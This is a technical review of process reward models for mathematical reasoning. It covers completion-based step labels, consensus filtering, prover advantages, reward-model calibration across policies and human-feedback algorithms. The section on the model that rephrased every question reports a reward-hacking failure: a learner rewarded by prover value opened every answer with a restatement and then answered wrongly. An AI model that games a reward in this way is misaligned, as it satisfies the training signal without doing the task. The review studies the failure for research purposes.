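When a completer placed the error too early, it was usually on a problem that it rarely solved. The pattern for errors placed too late depended more on the model. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good at correcting mistakes, they were concentrated in problems that it usually solved. For a Llama model from Meta, they were spread more evenly. So completers tend to be too harsh on problems they rarely solve, and a capable completer can be too lenient on problems it usually solves.

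### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on three kinds of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions by sampled completions, and labelled the same solutions again by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. For the third kind, they used 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

They gave each reward model two tests. On ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The benchmark scores this with F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

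F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

E is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and C is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution has a C of 100% but an F1 of zero. ProcessBench has four parts, ranging from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

In the other test, best of eight, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the reward model picked one. Only the final answer counted. The table also shows the result of taking the most common answer.

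| Source of labels | Samples | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Majority vote | – | – | – | – | 66.2 |

Human labels gave the best average F1 with less than a third of the data, and sampled completions gave the worst. The comparison between completions and the model judge is better controlled, because both were used to label the same solutions. The human labels come from PRM800K, which has different problems and solutions, so some of their advantage could be due to those differences.

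Labels from completions worked best on the easy problems and worst on the hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. This would be expected if the completer often failed to solve hard problems even from correct steps. But completions don't always make a reward model too strict. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the Math-Shepherd data, it accepted 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions and found the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

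### Why the two tests disagree

The order of the three reward models reversed in the best-of-eight test, although the differences there were much smaller. The model trained on sampled completions beat the one trained on human labels by one percentage point, and Minerva Math, one of the seven test sets, accounted for more than two thirds of that gap. None of the three models did better than a majority vote.

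The best-of-N test and ProcessBench reward different things. Suppose a model writes two solutions to the example problem. One contains step B, then finds the sign error, fixes it and ends with 24. The other starts with step A, makes a slip in the algebra and ends with 20. Both contain a wrong step, so a strict checker gives little basis for choosing between them. A reward model that forecasts the final answer will score the solution that ends with 24 higher, and the best-of-N test counts this as a success. On ProcessBench, the same reward model would lose credit if it failed to flag step B.

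Solutions like the first one, which reach the right answer by flawed working, are common enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found that flawed working was more common on harder problems. They also tested reward models on the 259 such solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. A model trained on PRM800K found the error in 28.2% of them, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data found it in 1.2%.

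How a developer should combine step scores also depends on what the scores measure. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the developer can reasonably judge the whole solution by multiplying the scores or taking the lowest. But scores from sampled completions are all forecasts of whether the final answer will be right. If the forecasts after three steps are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best estimate is 0.9, because it uses the most information, while the product is about 0.32. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that reward models trained on completions picked better solutions when they used only the last score, while models trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum. The main comparison used the product for every model, so it may understate how well models trained on completions can pick answers.

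Developers who tune reward models only to pick right answers may therefore push them towards forecasting. Zhang and colleagues found that four public process reward models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models behaved more like checkers of answers than of reasoning.

### Stronger completers

Wang and colleagues found that larger completers labeled steps more accurately. Xie and colleagues found no such pattern in 2026 when they compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels from PRM800K. In the table below, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column gives F1 after a correction that the next part describes.

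| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Maths model, 7 billion | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| General model, 7 billion | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| General model, 14 billion | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| General model, 32 billion | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest maths model had the highest F1 of the seven models, well above the 32-billion-parameter general model. Those two differ in training as well as size, so the gap doesn't show that greater size lowers F1. Within each family, size made little difference.

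The two findings are compatible because a stronger completer is better both at finishing a solution from correct steps and at repairing wrong ones. The table below uses invented success rates and eight completions per step to show how this affects hard labels.

| Completer | Success after a right step | Success after a wrong step | Right steps mislabelled | Wrong steps mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
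| Weak | 10% | 2% | 43% | 15% |
| Middling | 40% | 5% | 2% | 34% |
| Strong | 80% | 30% | 0% | 94% |

If right and wrong steps are equally common, the total error rate falls from 29% to 18% and then rises to 47%. Wang and colleagues used models from 2023, which may have been in the range where the error rate was still falling. Xie and colleagues used newer completers, which were probably better at correcting themselves.

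### Removing successes that depend on a repair

Xie and colleagues correct the labels by using a language model to check whether each completion that reached the right answer contains a later step that explicitly revises or rejects the step under test. If it does, they count that completion as a failure for the step under test, then compute the label as before.

In the example, completions from step B succeed because the model goes back and corrects the sign. The method would count these as failures, so B would get a label of 0. Step A needs no correction, so it would keep its label of 1. The method works only when the repair is visible in the text, so a completion with a second sign error that canceled the first would still count as a success.

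This filter can't help with correct steps from which the completer fails to reach the right answer, because a later failure is no evidence about whether the earlier step was sound. To handle these steps, Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the filtered labels and use it to score the training steps again. Where the model's score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain the model and repeat the process with smaller thresholds.

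They tested both stages with 128,000 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original hard labels, 44.3 after the filter and 57.4 after the repeated retraining. Best-of-eight accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). So a reward model can get better at detecting errors without getting worse at picking answers.

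Most of the improvement in F1 came from finding more errors. On OlympiadBench, the reward model's success rate at locating errors rose from 12.6% to 22.5% and then 35.8%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted barely changed, from 60.1% to 61.2% and then 60.5%. The retraining was mainly supposed to address correct steps that had low labels, but there is little sign that it did so on these hard problems.

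### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach, which they call consensus filtering. They labeled each solution both by sampled completions and by a model judge, and kept it only if the two methods agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of their 860,000 solutions. The reward model trained on the solutions that were left did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

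They then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reached an average F1 of 73.5. The judge, a model ten times larger, scored 61.2 when they prompted it to find the errors directly. A model can therefore learn to detect errors better than the judge that helped label its training data. This is probably because the two labeling methods make different mistakes, so labels they agree on are right more often than labels from either alone.

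Consensus filtering mostly discards disagreements between value and soundness instead of resolving them. A solution containing step B would normally be dropped from the data, because the judge would mark B as wrong while the completer would reach the right answer from it. The reward model therefore learns mainly from cases where the two kinds of judgment agree. Some of what it learned still carries over to cases where they disagree, since it found the error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but flawed working.

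The filter also helps explain why researchers disagree about soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues' reward models classified steps with 70.1% accuracy using soft labels and 63.3% using hard ones. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering, but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that giving a correct step a soft label of 0.4 makes it harder for the reward model to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Their results also got worse as they raised the number of successful completions required to call a step correct above one.

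### Allowing for the completer's ability

The success rate after a step should be compared with how often the completer solves the problem from the beginning. If it succeeds 20% of the time after a step, the step is probably wrong if it normally succeeds 90% of the time, but has done no harm if it normally succeeds 20% of the time. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the success rate after the step by the rate from the beginning, and call the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose this threshold after comparing the ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked as wrong still had at least one successful completion, so they would have counted as correct under the usual hard label.

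Ding and colleagues use the same ratio in SCAN, capped at 1, but only for steps near the apparent error. They label the first step from which no completion succeeds as 0, and use the ratio for the two steps before it, because the real error is often slightly earlier. All steps before those get a 1. They also discard solutions to problems that the completer rarely solves, where the labels are least reliable.

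SCAN trained a reward model on 101,000 solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written and labelled. The reward model's average F1 was 56.8, about the same as PRM800K's 56.5, and adding data from two other completers raised it to 59.1. Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 39.2 points, but their baseline of 19.9 is the score of a general maths model that they had only prompted to find errors, so the improvement doesn't measure the benefit of cleaning the labels.

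The two models have similar averages but make different mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the best SCAN model located 44.2% of errors, compared with 35.7% for the model trained on PRM800K. But it accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions as error-free, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model.

Dividing by the completer's overall success rate makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable, but the result is still a forecast of success, not a judgment of whether the step is sound. If the model in the example always starts by writing the two equations, its success rate on the whole problem is 45%. The ratio is then 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 for step A and 0.60/0.45 = 1.33 for step B, so both steps pass the threshold of 0.5 and the faulty step, B, still has the higher ratio. After the model's algebra improves, its overall success rate is 70% and the ratios become 1.14 for A and 0.86 for B, so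 the order of the steps still depends on how good the completer is at algebra.

### Keeping the two scores separate

The methods so far try to get a single score from the labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, instead train one model, BiRM, to give two scores. One output predicts whether each step is correct and learns from the verdicts of a large language model, DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts the chance of eventual success and learns from sampled completions. To rank partial solutions, they combine the outputs:

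score = correctness so far + β · predicted chance of success

The number β sets how much the forecast counts. In the example, if both outputs are accurate, step A scores 1 + 0.30β and step B scores 0 + 0.60β, so step A scores higher when β is below about 3.3. A developer can therefore decide how much extra chance of success would justify a faulty step, a choice that a single mixed score hides.

Chen and colleagues took the idea from A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points. A* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left. The analogy is loose because both terms in A* are parts of the same total distance. If a developer cares only about the final answer, an accurate forecast already includes the effect of any earlier mistakes, and adding a correctness score can only distort it. The correctness score can still help in practice because learned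 forecasts are inaccurate. It also helps a developer who cares about the reasoning for its own sake.

The experiments suggest that the two outputs make up for each other's weaknesses. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in reasoning steps, a model trained only on correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and a model trained only on forecasts was better later on. BiRM beat both throughout. When choosing among 512 solutions to each competition problem, BiRM was right 63.4% of the time, against 58.4% for the model trained on correctness and 57.6% for a majority vote. As the number of solutions grew, BiRM generally kept improving, while the other reward models tended to level off or get worse.

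### Labels without completions

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling completions for each step. They take the known answer and several wrong answers and calculate how a step changes the probability that a language model gives to each. The label for a step is:

[log p(right answer | problem, step) − log p(right answer | problem)] − the average of the same difference over the wrong answers

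For example, if a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of each wrong one, its label is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that changes none of these probabilities gets a label of zero. Lee and colleagues then rescale the labels to between 0 and 1 and train a reward model on them.

The method cut labelling time by 84% and generated text by 98% compared with sampling eight completions per step. Its AUC, which measures how well scores separate right steps from wrong ones, was 0.765, against 0.759 for completions. A reward model trained on its labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, against 38.8 for one trained on completion labels. The method's labels were noisy for the first step of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. Using completions for only that step raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 and still saved 70% of the labelling time.

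The model can't repair a wrong step here, because it doesn't continue the solution. But the label still depends on which model supplies the probabilities, and it measures movement towards the answer instead of soundness. A line that stated the right answer without justification could get a very high label.

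## Scoring a step by another model's chances of finishing

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards exist to help a model reach more right answers, and that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds one. They reject the assumption, behind most corrections to labels from sampled completions, that a step's label should match a judgment of its soundness. They propose rewarding a step for progress, meaning the change it makes to the chance of a right answer, and measuring that chance with a separate policy, called the prover, instead of the policy in training.

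Progress is the advantage of the step under the prover, written μ:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

In a written solution, V^μ(s) is the prover's success rate before the step and Q^μ(s, a) is its success rate after it. If the prover finishes correctly 40% of the time before the step and 55% after it, the step's progress is +0.15. A line that only restates the problem makes about zero progress.

### Why the learner's own advantage adds nothing

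Setlur and colleagues keep the reward for a right final answer and add progress to it. Each step is then trained on:

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the learner and α is the weight on the prover's term. The first term comes from the final-answer reward, which already trains the learner on the value of every step under π.

If the learner acts as its own prover, A^μ is A^π, which equals Q^π − V^π, and the sum becomes (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π. V^π depends only on the state, so subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged. The result is the gradient of ordinary outcome training multiplied by 1 + α, as if the trainer had raised the learning rate. In the algebra example, α = 1 changes the scores of steps A and B from 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.15 and 0.75, which doubles the gap but leaves B ahead.

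This argument applies to exact averages, but real training uses noisy samples. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it reinforces an early detour as much as the later step that repairs it. *ProbePO* (2026) describes a method that samples continuations from the current policy at a few points in a solution, then uses their results to shift credit between the parts without changing the solution's average credit. So the learner's own continuations can still help show which parts of a solution deserve credit. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge similar work by Kazemnejad and colleagues but argue that a well-chosen separate prover helps much more.

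### What a different prover can add

Another policy's values can prevent the stall in the two-choice task, where a learner that rarely picks x learns to avoid Right. If the prover is a policy that always goes right and picks x, its value is 1 for Right and 0.5 for Left, so the prover's term raises Right's score by 0.5α relative to Left's. With α = 1, the rate at which the logit of Right changes goes from p(1 − p)(q − 0.5) to p(1 − p)q, where p is the probability of Right and q the probability of x. This rate is never negative, so the learner never becomes less likely to go right. If it starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it picks x 99% of the time after fewer than 220 units of training time, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ without the prover. The learner's average reward dips slightly at first because it goes right more often before it has learned to pick x.

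A prover that almost always fails has an advantage near zero on most steps, so it would add almost nothing. The same is true of a prover that almost always succeeds, because it finishes correctly whether or not the step was useful. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover's success rate must differ between the actions the learner would take, and that the prover must not rank those actions too differently from the learner, or the two terms of the reward will conflict.

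They express these conditions as a lower bound. After one small update of size η, by the natural policy gradient with α = 1, they state that the learner's success rate rises by at least a constant times:

η · [variance of A^μ + average of A^μ · A^π]

The variance and the average product are both taken over the actions the learner chooses. The variance is large when the prover's success depends on the action, and the average product is negative when the prover and learner rank the actions in opposite orders.

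The bound can't be right for a single update. Suppose the learner has to enter a ten-digit code and guesses at random, while the prover knows the code. The variance of A^μ at the first digit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but the learner succeeds only once in ten billion attempts, and one small update barely changes that. The published proof drops a minus sign between two of its lines. The conditions are still a reasonable guide to which provers give useful feedback over many updates, but the support for them comes from experiments.

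Neither condition depends on whether a step is sound. In the algebra example, suppose the prover is the reference model that never rereads its work. Its success rate is 0.85 higher from step A, the sound step, than from step B, so the combined reward favors A once α exceeds 0.30/0.85, or about 0.35. If the prover is instead the reference model that checks everything, the combined reward favors the sign error even more strongly.

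### Best-of-K provers

A developer can build a prover out of the learner by giving it several attempts. The best-of-K policy samples K completions and keeps one with a right answer if there is one. If the learner finishes correctly with probability Q after a step, the formula for hard labels also gives the best-of-K prover's chance of success:

1 − (1 − Q)^K

Consider two steps on a hard problem, from which the learner succeeds 5% and 15% of the time.

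| Attempts (K) | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

When K · Q is small, the prover's success rate is roughly K · Q, so making K attempts instead of one multiplies the gap by about K and the variance by about K². Once the prover nearly always succeeds from both steps, the gap is close to zero. The best K therefore depends on how hard the problem is. For steps from which the learner succeeds 30% and 60% of the time, like A and B, best-of-2 widens the gap only from 0.30 to 0.33, and best-of-4 narrows it to 0.21.

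The formula increases with Q, so a best-of-K prover always ranks the actions in a given state as the learner does, and can neither contradict nor correct that ranking. If Left's reward of 0.5 in the two-choice task is treated as a 50% chance of success, every best-of-K prover prefers Left while the learner picks x less than half the time, so none of them would prevent the stall. These provers do change how strongly the learner responds in different states. They enlarge the differences between actions on hard problems, where the learner's own values are all close to zero.

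### Experiments with provers

Setlur and colleagues began with a toy task in which the learner writes ten numbers and earns a reward only if they contain a hidden run of five. One parameter set how strongly the prover favored the next correct number. The learner started at strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, about ten times more efficiently than with the final reward alone. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped.

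They then used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on competition maths problems. Nobody knows the right answer to a new problem in advance, so they trained reward models, which they call process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's advantage. They trained each one on more than 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 completions for each.

One use was beam search, in which a model writes several candidate next steps for each partial solution and continues only from those with the highest scores. Beam search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. The other use was reinforcement learning, where the combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model, both more than 7%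 above outcome training. It also needed only about a sixth as many samples to reach a given accuracy.

The best prover was often not the strongest:

| Learner | Use | Provers compared | Best prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Search | Best-of-K versions of the learner | Best-of-4 |
| 2 billion | Search | 2, 9 and 27 billion | 9 billion |
| 9 billion | Search | 2, 9 and 27 billion | 27 billion |
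| 27 billion | Search | 2, 9 and 27 billion | 9 billion |
| 2 billion | Reinforcement learning | 2 and 9 billion | 2 billion |
| 9 billion | Reinforcement learning | 2 and 9 billion | 2 billion |

In two rows, a smaller prover was the best choice for a larger learner. Weak provers can clearly help, but these comparisons don't show that weakness itself is an advantage. In both rows, the same-size prover was the learner itself or an earlier version of it, and such a prover should add little. A different model as strong as the learner might have done as well as the smaller one.

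The combined reward also kept the models' answers more varied. Setlur and colleagues measured how often at least one of N attempts was right. For N of 64 or more, the 2-billion-parameter model did worse after outcome training than before any reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. The model trained with the combined reward did better than the outcome-trained one at every N up to 128. It also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A prover can reward the steps that made progress in a failed solution, while a final-answer reward pushes down every step.

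All of these results measure how often the final answer was right, and nobody checked the steps leading to it. They therefore support Setlur and colleagues' claim about what helps a learner succeed, but don't show how prover rewards affect the soundness of the learner's steps.

### The model that rephrased every question

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's value, Q^μ, instead of its advantage. With a strong prover, the learner began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and rarely got much further. Asked for x² + y² − z² + 2xy with x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4, it restated the question, wrote that it would substitute the values, and answered −2 instead of −12. Several training runs ended in the same way.

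A strong prover succeeds about as often after a restated question as before it. If that is 90% of the time, the restatement has a value of 0.90 and an advantage of 0. With exact averages, the choice between the two scores wouldn't matter, because only differences between steps affect the gradient and every alternative first step would also have a value of about 0.90. But a learner that samples one step at a time gets a large positive reward when scored by value, and reinforces whatever it just wrote. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to this noise, which the advantage removes by subtracting the prover's success rate before the step.

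Later work offers some independent support for scoring changes instead of levels. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on ordinary completion labels and another on labels based on the combined reward, with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model as the prover. The prover-based labels raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 27.7 to 36.6 and accuracy in choosing among eight solutions from 45.4% to 47.2%. But these labels required 2.4 times as much generated text, and Lee and colleagues' own method, which needs almost none, did about as well on ProcessBench and better on the other two tests of step quality and answer choice. Lee and colleagues didn't use any of the reward models for reinforcement learning, which is where Setlur and colleagues report their largest gains.

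Progress isn't meant to measure correctness, but using it still improved error detection. This is probably because a sudden fall in value points to the step that caused it, while a low value may only mean that the problem is hard. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) agrees with Setlur and colleagues about the purpose of these models and argues that researchers should evaluate them by how they affect the policies trained with them.

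### Any policy's advantage keeps the same optimum

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using a weak prover does not change the learner's goal. If a trainer uses the advantage of any policy μ as the reward for each step, the policy that earns the most reward is also the best policy for the original task.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a result by Kakade and Langford. For any two policies π and μ:

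J(π) − J(μ) = the expected sum of A^μ(s, a) over the steps that π takes

J is the expected return on the original task. For written solutions, the lemma follows from adding up the advantages. Suppose μ's success rate starts at 0.4, moves to 0.7 after the first step, falls to 0.5 after the second, and becomes 1 when the third step gives the right answer. The advantages are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5. They add up to 0.6, the final result minus the starting rate. The intermediate rates always cancel, so each solution's total is its original reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant can't change which policy is best.

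Q-values don't cancel in this way. In the same solution they are 0.7, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.2, and a longer solution could have a higher total. Jia and colleagues give a small task in which adding up Q-values leads to the wrong policy. The learner first goes to room b or room c, for no reward. It can then choose a reward of 1 or 0 in b, or 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The best plan is to go to b and take 1. The reference policy μ goes to b but takes the worse option in either room, so its Q-values are 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c.

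| Route, with the better option at the end | True return | Total of Q^μ | Total of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the total of Q^μ goes to c and loses 1/3. The Q-values count the reward at c twice, once when it is predicted and again when it is received. The advantages exactly match the true returns because μ earns nothing in this task.

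Jia and colleagues extend the result to estimated advantages, where the possible loss grows with the number of steps, the error in the estimates, and how poorly the training data cover the steps other policies would take.

Q-values can still guide a learner if it compares them at each choice and doesn't add them up. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to an extreme case, a policy that acts at random. The values of a policy in training keep changing, but a random policy's values stay fixed. They can be enough to guide a learner when each step only adds text and the final reward is 1 or 0, because a random policy has some chance of success from a point only if a right answer is still reachable from there. A learner that always takes the step with the highest random value therefore keeps a right answer within reach and must eventually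 arrive at one. Estimating those values is difficult, since random text almost never solves a maths problem.

### Optimum and speed of learning

Setlur and colleagues find that the choice of prover matters a great deal, while Jia and colleagues prove that every policy's advantage leads to the same optimum. Both can be true because the theorem describes the result of perfect optimization, while the experiments measure how quickly a real learner improves.

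If the prover can never finish a solution, every step has an advantage of zero until the learner itself writes the answer. These advantages are a correct reward, with the right optimum, but they contain no more information than the final-answer check. Jia and colleagues also prove that learning from a fixed set of solutions with only final rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning with rewards for every step, if the data cover the relevant steps well enough. They conclude that any large practical benefit of step rewards probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. Slow exploration is one such limit, and Setlur and colleagues' provers are meant to speed it up.

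The two groups also assign credit differently, which affects the guarantee. When a learner treats the advantages as ordinary rewards, it credits each step with that step's advantage plus all the later ones. These add up to the final result minus V^μ(s), by the same cancellation as before. Since V^μ(s) depends only on the state, the gradient with exact averages is the same as in outcome training, whichever policy supplies the advantages. Setlur and colleagues' formula credits a step only with its own progress under the prover, so their reward can move a learner in a different direction from outcome training, as in the two-choice task.

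This is also why the guarantee doesn't carry over. Suppose the learner in the two-room task already takes the better option in each room and only has to choose a room. Its own values are 1 for b and 2/3 for c. Adding α times μ's advantages gives 1 for b and 2/3 + α/2 for c, so c has the higher score whenever α is above 2/3. The learner then settles on the worse room. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 and α = 3 in reinforcement learning, and their models still improved, so their provers evidently didn't distort the scores this badly. But a prover that helps at the beginning can hold a learner back later. Setlur and colleagues kept their provers fixed throughout training, and they name the choice of prover for a changing learner as an open problem.

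### Using a reward model with another policy

A prover's values differ from the learner's by design. The same difference arises by accident when a developer trains a reward model on one model's completions and then uses it to forecast another model's success. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two:

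r − Q^π₂ = (r − Q^π₁) + (Q^π₁ − Q^π₂)

Here r is the reward model's score, π₁ is the policy that produced its training labels, and π₂ is the policy now using it. Suppose r is 0.65 for a step from which π₁ finishes 60% of the time and π₂ finishes 30% of the time. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 comes from the reward model's inaccuracy and 0.30 from the change of policy. More training data of the same kind could remove only the 0.05.

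Qiao and colleagues tested this with problems that combine text and images. When the same policy supplied both the labels and the test completions, the errors in the scores centered on zero for familiar kinds of problems. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the test completions, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that widely used reward models for maths also overestimate the chances of success. They compared the reward models' scores with the success rates of completions sampled from six language models. As they point out, a reward model receives the problem and the partial solution but no information about which model will continue. It must therefore give a step the same score whether a strong or a weak model takes over, and that score can't be accurate for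 both.

Park and colleagues measured the mismatch by expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar size and averages the gap between predicted and actual success. On 500 competition problems, the error was 0.28 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.10 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. On harder problems from the American AIME contest, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. They say that the overestimates are worse for weaker models. This fits the results on the first set of problems, but on the AIME problems the 1-billion Llama model had the smallest error and a much stronger reasoning model had the largest.

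Part of this optimism comes from treating a score for whether a step is sound as a forecast of whether the model will finish. The main reward model in these tests was the one that Zhang and colleagues built to check whether steps are correct. Such a checker should give step A a score close to 1, even if the model that continues from it finishes only 30% of the time. That score overestimates this model's chance of finishing, but it may still be an accurate rating of the step.

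### When the size of the score matters

Overestimates are harmless if a developer uses the scores only to rank solutions. As Park and colleagues note, any transformation that keeps the order the same leaves the choice of the best solution unchanged. The actual probability matters when a developer uses it to decide how many attempts to buy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

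N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

A model with p = 0.30 needs 13 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. If the reward model's estimate of p is 0.90, the formula gives 2 attempts, and the real chance of a success is only 51%.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues sampled each model's own completions on 500 training problems and retrained the last layer of the reward model to match the success rates. They had it predict a range, including a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed 90% of the time. To train that estimate, they penalized guesses that were too high nine times as heavily as guesses that were too low by the same amount. The correction cut the average calibration error of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.28 to 0.09 on the competition problems. For the reasoning model with the largest error on AIME, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

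The table shows accuracy on the competition problems when the formula sets the number of attempts, up to 64.

| Model | One attempt | Always 64 | Original scores | Recalibrated scores | Share of the 64 attempts used after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |

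With the original scores, the formula allotted every model about one attempt per problem, which removed nearly all the benefit of repeated sampling. Recalibration restored most of that benefit and gave the weaker models more attempts. On the AIME problems it reduced sampling only slightly, because the corrected scores were so low that the formula allotted more than 90% of the full budget.

Qiao and colleagues correct the scores without using completions from the new policy. They train several reward models, give more weight to those that best explain held-out data, and then shift weight towards those that predict lower scores. If two equally reliable models predict 0.4 and 0.8, the result might be 0.52 instead of 0.60. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates and better search results. But the correction always lowers the score, and its size depends on how much the reward models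 disagree, not on which policy continues from the step. It therefore suits the usual case, in which the labelling policy is stronger than the new one, but would make the forecast worse for a new policy that is stronger than the labeller.

### Ranking with mismatched pairs

Recalibration by a fixed rule can't help when two policies would rank the steps in different orders. *PRM-BAS* (2025) tests how much it matters which policy's completions a reward model is trained on, using problems with images. The researchers trained one reward model on completions by Qwen2-VL-7B and another on completions by its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used each to guide a search by the older model. The older model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 53.8% without guidance, 61.1% with the mismatched reward model and 62.3% with the matching one, so the mismatched model raised accuracy by 7.3 points, compared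 with 8.5 for the matching one.

A reward model trained on both sets of completions also improved four models that had supplied none of its data, by between 3.0 and 11.3 points. The researchers attribute the smaller gains of two InternVL models, compared with two Qwen models, to a writing style absent from the reward model's training data. The evidence for that is mixed, since the smaller InternVL model gained 7.5 points and one of the Qwen models only 6.6. Related models of similar strength probably agree about most steps, which would explain why a reward model trained on other models' completions ranks steps much better than it predicts the actual chances of success.

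In reinforcement learning, the mismatch grows during training because each update moves the learner away from the policy that produced the labels. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop that limits the drift. In each round, the trainer collects fresh rollouts from the current policy, fits a reward model to them, and updates the policy while keeping it close to the one that produced the rollouts.

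*V₀* (2026) describes an alternative that makes the policy part of the value model's input. The model is given a list of problems the policy has attempted, each marked as a success or failure, and predicts whether the policy will solve a new one. It can do this without retraining for a policy it has never encountered, and the list can be updated as a policy improves. So far it predicts success only from the start of a problem, not after each step.

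## Human feedback and what people expect the AI to do next

A person judging an AI's action usually can't sample completions to see what the AI might do next. They may predict it instead, but their feedback, such as a button press or a choice between two options, doesn't show whether they did. Researchers designing algorithms that learn from this feedback therefore have to assume what it means, and they have made conflicting assumptions.

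### What a trainer means by "good"

TAMER and COACH are two algorithms for learning from a trainer who watches the learner act and gives positive or negative marks. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains how they differ. TAMER assumes that the trainer has a desired policy in mind, and that each mark estimates the value of an action if the learner followed that policy from then on. The desired policy doesn't change as the learner improves, so the same action in the same situation should always get the same mark. TAMER fits a function to all the marks given so far and takes the action with the highest predicted mark.

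MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm treats each mark as the action's advantage over the learner's current behavior, so "good" means "better than what you usually do here". It uses the mark where a policy gradient method would use its own estimate of the advantage.

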